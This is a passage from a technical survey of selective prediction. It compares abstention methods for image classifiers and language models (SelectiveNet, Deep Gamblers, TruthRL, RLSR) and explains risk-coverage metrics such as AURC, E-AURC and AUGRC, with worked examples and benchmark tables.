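Two later methods do not require setting coverage before training. Deep Gamblers (Liu Ziyin et al., 2019) and Self-Adaptive Training (Lang Huang et al., 2020) add an extra class to the classifier's output to represent abstention. The model abstains when the probability of that class is above a threshold, which a user can change without retraining.

No training example belongs to the extra class, so the loss has to make it useful. Deep Gamblers treats the output as a set of bets and uses the loss

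−log( p(true class) + p(abstain) / o )

where o is a number between 1 and the number of classes. Suppose o is 2 and the network puts 60% on a wrong class and 40% on abstaining. The loss is then the same as if it had put 20% on the right class, which is much better than putting everything on the wrong one. A smaller o makes abstaining more attractive.

In Deep Gamblers, o stays the same for easy and hard examples. Self-Adaptive Training instead adjusts to each example. After a period of ordinary training, it keeps a running mix of the given label and the network's own predictions. Let t be the weight that this mix gives to the labelled class. The loss is

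−[ t · log p(labelled class) + (1 − t) · log p(abstain) ]

For an easy example, t stays near 1 and the loss is close to ordinary cross-entropy. If the network keeps giving the label a low probability, t falls, and at t = 0.3 the loss puts 70% of its weight on the abstain class.

### Did the selection head help?

Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, tested whether these methods' results came from how they choose what to answer. They trained a model with each method, discarded its selection head or abstain class, and ranked the predictions by softmax response. The classifier stayed the same, so any change in error came from the ranking. Their main test used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, because error rates on CIFAR-10 were too low to separate the methods well.

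| Training | Error at full coverage | 80% coverage, own selector | 80% coverage, softmax response | 50% coverage, own selector | 50% coverage, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.32% | – | 4.99% | – | 1.08% |
| SelectiveNet | 13.77% | 6.00% | 4.47% | 1.05% | 0.85% |
| Deep Gamblers | 13.49% | 5.21% | 4.52% | 1.55% | 1.31% |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 13.58% | 5.20% | 4.46% | 1.18% | 0.88% |

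At 80% coverage, an ordinary network with softmax response made fewer errors than any of the three specialized methods with its own selector. When the specialized methods used softmax response instead, their error rates were about half a percentage point lower than the ordinary network's. Their error rates were also 0.5 to 0.8 points lower at full coverage, where no selection takes place. This fits Feng and colleagues' explanation that the special losses produce a slightly better classifier. For SelectiveNet at 80% coverage, using the selection head instead of softmax response raised the error rate by about three times as much as the better classifier lowered it.

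The selection head has its own learned parameters, which may not generalize from the training set to new images. Feng and colleagues show images that the head accepted even though SelectiveNet's classifier got them wrong with low confidence, and others that it rejected even though the classifier got them right with high confidence. At very low coverage, training itself failed. A SelectiveNet trained for 10% coverage got 99% of its answers wrong, the same as random guessing among 100 classes. Using softmax response instead did not help, because the prediction head had failed too. Feng and colleagues suspect that with such a low target, the network can ignore almost all its training examples without increasing the loss much.

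The CIFAR-10 results are less clear. Replacing the selector in Deep Gamblers raised its error at 70% coverage from 0.30% to 0.43%, a difference of only about nine images, and Feng and colleagues draw no conclusion from gaps of this size. Their own version of SelectiveNet had an error of 0.42% at the same coverage, which matches what Geifman and El-Yaniv had reported for softmax response. But the ordinary network in Feng and colleagues' experiments had an error of 0.55%, so SelectiveNet's training still gave it an advantage.

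Feng and colleagues then tried to improve the classifier further with a small entropy penalty, which pushes the network towards more confident predictions. On a dataset of car models at 70% coverage, Self-Adaptive Training had 21.3% error with its own selector and 20.7% with softmax response. Combining softmax response with the entropy penalty reduced error to 15.8%. Most of that gain again came from a better classifier, since the penalty also lowered error at full coverage from 37.7% to 32.5%.

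### The benchmark on 44 datasets

Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets, at coverages from 70% to 99%. They divided each method's error by that of a rule that always predicts the most common class, so that hard and easy datasets counted equally. On tasks with more than two classes, an ordinary network with softmax response had a relative error of 0.127 at 70% coverage, and an ensemble, which averages the softmax responses of several networks, had 0.117. These were the two best methods on average, both on these tasks and on two-class tasks.

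The ensemble ranked first at every coverage, but at least nine methods were always statistically indistinguishable from it. SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, with their own selectors, each fell significantly behind the leaders at least once. SelectiveNet with softmax response did not, which supports Feng and colleagues. However, SelectiveNet did fall behind when it used both softmax response and the entropy penalty, and Self-Adaptive Training did not fall behind with its own abstain class. The benchmark therefore supports softmax response as a default but does not confirm that Feng and colleagues' full recipe is best. Pugnana and colleagues also used a single architecture per dataset and, to save computation, tuned SelectiveNet at only three coverages, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

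They also found that, on seven two-class datasets in which one class was rare, most methods declined the rare class disproportionately often. SelectiveNet was the worst. At 70% coverage, the rare class's share of the accepted cases was only 37.5% of its share of the data. If one loan applicant in five defaults, for example, defaulters would make up about 7.5% of the applications the system decided itself. If its error rate on those applications was low, that would be largely because it had passed many of the difficult cases to someone else.

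### Training language models for selective prediction

Google's ASPIRE, from 2023, was an early attempt to train language models for selective prediction. Chen and Yoon (2024) note in *Introducing ASPIRE for selective prediction in LLMs* that a language model generates text piece by piece and has no built-in confidence score for a whole answer. ASPIRE first improves the model's answers on a task by tuning a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors added to the input. It then teaches the model to evaluate its own sampled answers. In one example, OPT-2.7B named vitamin C, instead of vitamin K, as the vitamin that helps blood to clot. ASPIRE gave this answer a selection score of 0.1, so a threshold could withhold it. The threshold is outside the model, so ASPIRE's coverage remains adjustable, unlike SelectiveNet's. Its developers worked only with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters that had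 not been trained to follow instructions.

*SelectLLM* (Mao, Durand and colleagues, 2026) is closer to SelectiveNet. It builds selective prediction into fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a language model to a task. It adopts SelectiveNet's central idea of training end to end for performance "over the covered domain", a phrase that also appears in the abstract of *SelectiveNet*. The method comes from RBC Borealis (formerly Borealis AI), where most of Feng's co-authors worked, and the NeurIPS conference listed it in 2025 as *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction*. Mao and colleagues report that it significantly outperformed standard baselines on TriviaQA, common-sense questions and questions about medical concepts, with better abstention and high accuracy. A lower error rate after fine-tuning does not show that the model has become better at choosing when to abstain, since fine-tuning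 can also improve its answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) instead trains for AURC, which covers all thresholds at once.

### Abstention training against thresholds

Many language model researchers train the model itself to say "I don't know". R-Tuning (2024) trains the model to follow each answer with a statement that it is sure or unsure, depending on whether it got that question right before this training. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and usually 0 for abstaining. UCPO also uses reinforcement learning, but adjusts the credit for abstaining during training.

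TruthRL's reward is a version of Chow's penalty for abstention. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is 2p − 1, so with a reward of r for abstaining, the model should answer when p is above (1 + r)/2. Changing r from +0.5 to −0.5 should lower this threshold from 75% to 25% and raise coverage. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with each reward in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, coverage on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose only from 46.4% to 50.1%. Across three rewards, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. So a user who wants different coverage can't reliably get it even by retraining the model.

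Models trained to abstain therefore have different coverages, which makes their error rates hard to compare. For each trained model, Zhang and colleagues set a confidence threshold on the starting model so that both answered the same share of questions. They then split the difference in risk into two parts, answering ability and distinguishing ability. Answering ability is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered. Distinguishing ability is the share of declined questions that the starting model had got wrong.

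In their figures for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the starting model gets about 398 of 1,000 questions wrong. TruthRL answers 727 and declines 273. Declining the same number with a threshold on semantic entropy removes 237 of the wrong answers and leaves 161, or 22.1% of the questions answered. TruthRL is no better at choosing what to decline, since it declines 235 of the questions that the starting model got wrong. But training also corrected a net 45 answers, which leaves 118 errors, or 16.2%.

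The same thing happened on average across three models and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL's distinguishing ability was 84.3%, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy, and its answering ability added 5.1 points. In this split, the score for declined questions is based on the starting model's mistakes, so TruthRL can get credit for declining a question that the trained model would have answered correctly.

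If the benefit comes from better answers, ordinary training for accuracy should provide it too. Zhang and colleagues trained the same starting models with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, then put a threshold on the score from a correctness probe. They call this TAPS. The table shows the average error rates when each alternative matches the coverage of the abstention-trained model.

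| Abstention training | Its error rate | Semantic entropy threshold on the starting model | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, reward 0 for abstaining | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

Even a threshold on the untrained model beat R-Tuning and UCPO. TAPS needed the accuracy training to beat TruthRL, and the result was still close. Across all three TruthRL rewards, TAPS had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average over all 27. That average lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three, where TAPS was 5.1 points better. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points worse on average. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the questions have short factual answers, so the results could differ for larger models or longer tasks.

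Accuracy training also often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, particularly for Llama-3.1-8B. A probe refitted after training largely avoided the problem, but refitting it requires answers labelled right or wrong.

Zhang and colleagues compare their result with Feng and colleagues' finding. Both found that training to abstain helped mainly because it improved the predictions. Zhang and colleagues did not replicate the finding that a simple score selects better than a learned mechanism. Average token likelihood is the closest counterpart of softmax response for written answers, but only 59.5% of the questions it declined were ones the starting model had got wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. Semantic entropy matched TruthRL, but in this experiment it required sampling ten extra answers to every question.

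Feng and colleagues could also remove a learned selector and rank every prediction again, but TruthRL produces no answer to rank when it abstains. So Zhang and colleagues could only add a probe to the answers TruthRL gave, which can lower coverage but not raise it. On Qwen3-8B, this combination did about as well as TAPS on TriviaQA. On the other two datasets, it was sometimes better at low coverage, while TAPS was better near TruthRL's own coverage.

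## AURC and the scoring of confidence across all thresholds

A confidence threshold picks out one point on the risk-coverage curve. Researchers who compare confidence scores rarely know which point a future user will need, and the better score at 90% coverage may be the worse one at 50%. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, therefore proposed averaging selective risk over all coverages. This average is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, and lower is better. For n predictions sorted from most to least confident,

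AURC = (1/n) · Σ (from k = 1 to n) [errors among the k most confident predictions / k]

For the ten answers from the first section, with mistakes at ranks 4, 8 and 10, AURC is 0.153.

No ranking could bring the AURC to zero, because full coverage includes the three wrong answers. If all three were ranked last, the AURC would be 0.065. Geifman and colleagues subtract this minimum to get the excess AURC, or E-AURC, which is 0.088 here. A perfect ranking has an E-AURC of 0. For a large sample with error rate r, the minimum AURC is about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

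Nadeem and colleagues had already compared classifiers across all thresholds in 2009, using accuracy-rejection curves, which plot accuracy against the share of inputs declined. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that these curves carry the same information as risk-coverage curves, since accuracy is one minus selective risk and rejection is one minus coverage. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is 1 − AURC, or 0.847 for the ten answers.

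### Ranking and calibration

Geifman and colleagues wanted to measure ranking separately from calibration. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Geifman and colleagues treated ranking as the core problem because good methods for calibrating a trained network already existed. Common measures such as the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, combine ranking and calibration.

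They first used E-AURC to study how confidence changes during training. On CIFAR-100, the network from about halfway through training ranked the most confident images best, and the final network was one of the worst. They kept the final network's predictions but averaged the confidence scores from 30 snapshots saved over the last 60% of training. This cut the E-AURC of softmax response from 0.0510 to 0.0399 on CIFAR-100, but only from 0.0997 to 0.0961 on ImageNet.

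### Confidence in 523 image classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections, mainly using softmax response as the confidence score. To isolate the effect of a training method, they compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they were trained with it. AUC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, ranged from 77% to 88% across the models.

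Knowledge distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs, improved AUC the most. It helped even when the imitated network was much worse at ranking its own predictions, and Galil and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method, also improved ranking in most models. It divides the network's raw class scores by a constant before the softmax step. This never changes the predicted class, but it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose two images each have a leading class with a raw score of 2. The first image has one other class at 1, and the second has ten others at −1. Their softmax responses are 0.73 and 0.67. Dividing the raw scores by 0.5 doubles the gaps and gives 0.88 and 0.98, so the second image now ranks higher. The models whose AUC improved tended to have a constant below 1.

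The best rankings came from a group of vision transformers, image classifiers built on the architecture behind language models. One of them reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage and 95% accuracy at 80% coverage. No other type of model could answer more than 30% of the images at 99% accuracy. Vision transformers trained with some other recipes did much worse, so the architecture alone does not explain the result. These accuracies were observed on the test images, so a user who needed a guarantee of 99% would have to run something like SGR and accept lower coverage.

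Galil and colleagues relied on AUC and on coverage at a required accuracy, because AURC depends heavily on how accurate the model is. They imagine two models that predict stock movements. The first is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. The second is right only 40% of the time, but has a confidence of 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor could follow the second model's confident predictions and never lose. Yet the first model has the better AURC, 0.05 compared with about 0.23 by Geifman and colleagues' formula. (Galil and colleagues give 0.12 for the second model, which leads to the same order.)

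The same thing happened with real classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better AURC than a small vision transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM. But the transformer's accuracy was above 95% at every coverage below 50%, while EfficientNet's did not exceed 95% at any coverage.

E-AURC gives the second stock model a perfect 0, but accuracy still has some effect on the score. Galil and colleagues show this with two models whose confidence never varies, so neither can rank its predictions. Their E-AURC is 0.178 at 80% accuracy and 0.318 at 20% accuracy.

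In 2018, Geifman and colleagues called E-AURC suitable for comparing different problems and noted that it was higher on harder datasets. Some of that increase comes from the error rate alone. At error rate r, a random ranking has an E-AURC of about −(1 − r) ln(1 − r), which gives a baseline for each dataset.

| Dataset | Error rate | E-AURC of softmax response | E-AURC of a random ranking | Ratio |
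|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 0.0048 | 0.062 | 8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.2% | 0.0510 | 0.244 | 21% |
| ImageNet | 30.4% | 0.0997 | 0.252 | 40% |

The E-AURC for CIFAR-100 is nearly 11 times that for CIFAR-10, but less than three times as high when each is measured relative to a random ranking. Softmax response ranks predictions worse on the harder datasets, though the difference is smaller than in the raw figures.

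### Less specific answers instead of abstention

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, let an uncertain classifier give a broader answer instead of abstaining. Suppose a model gives each of three malignant types of brain tumour a probability of 33%. With a threshold of 50%, an ordinary selective predictor would abstain, although the total probability that the tumour is malignant is 99%. Goren and colleagues arrange the classes in a tree. Their method starts at the most likely class and moves up the tree until the total probability of the classes below is high enough.

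Coverage then has to reflect how specific an answer is. A single class counts as 1, the top of the tree counts as 0, and a group of n classes out of N counts as 1 − ln n / ln N. A group of ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes therefore counts as two-thirds. Across 1,115 ImageNet models, climbing the tree instead of abstaining outright lowered the average area under this adapted curve from 0.0423 to 0.0365.

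### Confident mistakes and AUGRC

Traub and colleagues object to how AURC weights mistakes. Selective risk divides the number of mistakes by the number of answers given, so a single mistake makes a large difference at low coverage. A mistake at rank 1 counts at every coverage, while one at rank 10 counts only when the model answers everything. They propose the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which divides the number of accepted mistakes by the total number of inputs. For the ten answers, this generalized risk is 0, 0, 0, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 30%, averaging 0.11.

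| Rank of a mistake among ten answers | Contribution to AURC | Contribution to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.034 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

The mistake at rank 4 accounts for more than 70% of the AURC of the ten answers. In AUGRC, a mistake's contribution falls by the same amount with each step down the ranking. If a user chose the coverage at random, AUGRC would be the average share of all inputs that get a wrong answer. With accuracy a, AUC on a scale from 0 to 1, and a large sample,

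AUGRC = a(1 − a)(1 − AUC) + ½(1 − a)²

The first term penalizes ranking wrong answers above right ones, and the second is what remains when the ranking is perfect. Raising either accuracy or AUC always lowers AUGRC, but this is not true of AURC. Suppose one model gets two of ten answers wrong, at ranks 1 and 10, and another gets three wrong, at ranks 4, 5 and 7. The first has higher accuracy (80% against 70%) and a slightly higher AUC (50% against 48%). Its AUGRC is better (0.11 against 0.17), but its AURC is worse (0.303 against 0.242).

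On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that a Deep Gamblers network using its abstain class had a worse AURC than a network using Monte Carlo dropout, even though it had higher accuracy and a better ranking. The difference came from a handful of confident mistakes, out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. AURC can therefore penalize a model heavily for labelling errors in the test set.

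They then compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, the Deep Gamblers score rose from eighth place to third. But in their full table of results for the original test sets, the method that came first on each dataset was the same under both measures.

Giving confident mistakes extra weight can also be reasonable. In the example with ten answers, a user who accepts only the three most confident ones gets one wrong answer from the first model and none from the second. That user would be right to choose the second, which is also the better model by AURC. AUGRC suits an operator who counts mistakes over all cases, including those passed to someone else. Traub and colleagues themselves recommend selective risk for evaluating a system at a fixed threshold.

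EfficientNet would probably also have scored better than the vision transformer on AUGRC, which gives more weight than AURC to high coverage, where EfficientNet was stronger. This is certain if the two risk-coverage curves cross only once. To choose between the models, a user who needs accuracy above 95% has to look at the curves or at the coverage each model reaches at that accuracy.

### AURC in language model evaluation

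Traub and colleagues describe AURC as the most common measure that covers all thresholds, and researchers now use it for language models too. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested six models on scientific claims from SciFact and biomedical questions from PubMedQA. In their system, the language model breaks a claim into conditions, and a separate, smaller model checks each condition against the evidence. The confidence score comes from this checker, so the results provide little information about the language models' own confidence.

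Abdaljalil and colleagues report that abstention often halved the error rate, but on PubMedQA, declining the least confident fifth of the questions raised the error rate of all six models. The rate rose from 44% to 46.3% for Flan-T5-large and from 65% to 65.6% for GPT-5.2. These were the most and least accurate models on that dataset, and they had the lowest and highest AURC, 0.389 and 0.464. On SciFact, declining the same share of questions lowered error rates from about 60% to about 50%, a contrast with PubMedQA that AURC alone would not have shown.

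Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, use AURC to evaluate models that write image captions, citing Geifman and colleagues for the metric. A caption can be any sentence, so there is no fixed list of classes from which to compute softmax response. Instead, they use a separate model to score how well the caption matches the image, and make that score more stable using similar images and captions from a database. To draw a risk-coverage curve, they also have to label each caption right or wrong. They do this by setting a cut-off on its similarity to a reference caption, so the AURC depends on that cut-off.

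### AURC as a training reward

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* turns AURC into a reward for reinforcement learning. The method, RLSR, trains a language model to answer and then state its confidence. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence. An alternative, RLCR, subtracts a Brier penalty to encourage calibration.

AURC is awkward as a reward because a prediction's effect on it depends on its rank among all the others. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) expresses AURC as an average of losses, each weighted by confidence rank, and RLSR uses weights of this kind. At each training step it pools 1,536 sampled answers, 32 for each of 48 questions, and sorts them by stated confidence. With N answers in the pool, the answer at position r from the bottom gets the weight

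α = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

In a pool of ten, the least confident answer has a weight of 0.1 and the most confident one has 2.93. Adding up the weights of the wrong answers and dividing by N gives AURC exactly. But a reward based on that sum would not directly reward the model for being more confident in its correct answers. RLSR therefore gives a correct answer a reward of +α and a wrong one −α, where α is the answer's weight. The average reward is then 1 − 2 × AURC, so the best possible ranking is unchanged. For the ten answers from the first section, the average reward is 0.69.

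The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same question. If all 32 answers are wrong, the usual reward gives each a 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. RLSR gives lower rewards to the more confident wrong answers, so the model can still learn to be less confident.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B. After training on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the results were:

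| Training | AURC on HotPotQA | Accuracy at 10% coverage on HotPotQA | AURC on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 46.0% | 0.44 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.46 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.41 |

With training on maths problems, the advantage over RLCR was much smaller, at 0.24 against 0.26 on maths datasets and 0.45 against 0.47 on other datasets. RLCR remained better calibrated in both cases.

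RLSR's accuracy at full coverage was similar to the other trained models' and sometimes slightly lower, so its improvement in AURC came mainly from ranking. For SelectiveNet and TruthRL, by contrast, most of the benefit came from better predictions. On questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong, RLSR's average stated confidence was 0.89 for right answers and 0.52 for wrong ones. For the model rewarded only for correct answers, the figures were 1.00 and 0.98. A user of that model would do better with a different confidence score, but RLSR also had the best or equal-best AURC with every other score tested.

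A good AURC does not guarantee useful coverage at a strict error limit. In a test on medical exam questions, models trained on HotPotQA had to reach 75% accuracy, using thresholds chosen on one set of questions and applied to another. RLSR reached 78.9% on the second set but answered only 3.0% of it, about 38 of 1,273 questions. RLCR reached 72.2% on about 18 questions, and one more correct answer would have put it above the target. These samples are too small to show which method is better. For RLSR, a binomial bound of the kind SGR uses would put the true error rate below about 35% with 95% confidence, which is not enough to guarantee the 25% limit.

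*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* describes itself as the first work, to its developers' knowledge, to propose aligning pretrained language models with selective prediction. That claim is hard to sustain if read broadly, because ASPIRE and SelectLLM had already trained language models for selective prediction. Others had also trained classifiers on AURC, as the paper acknowledges. RLSR adds the use of AURC as a reinforcement learning reward for a language model. The paper's abstract on the ICML conference site does not include the claim to be first.
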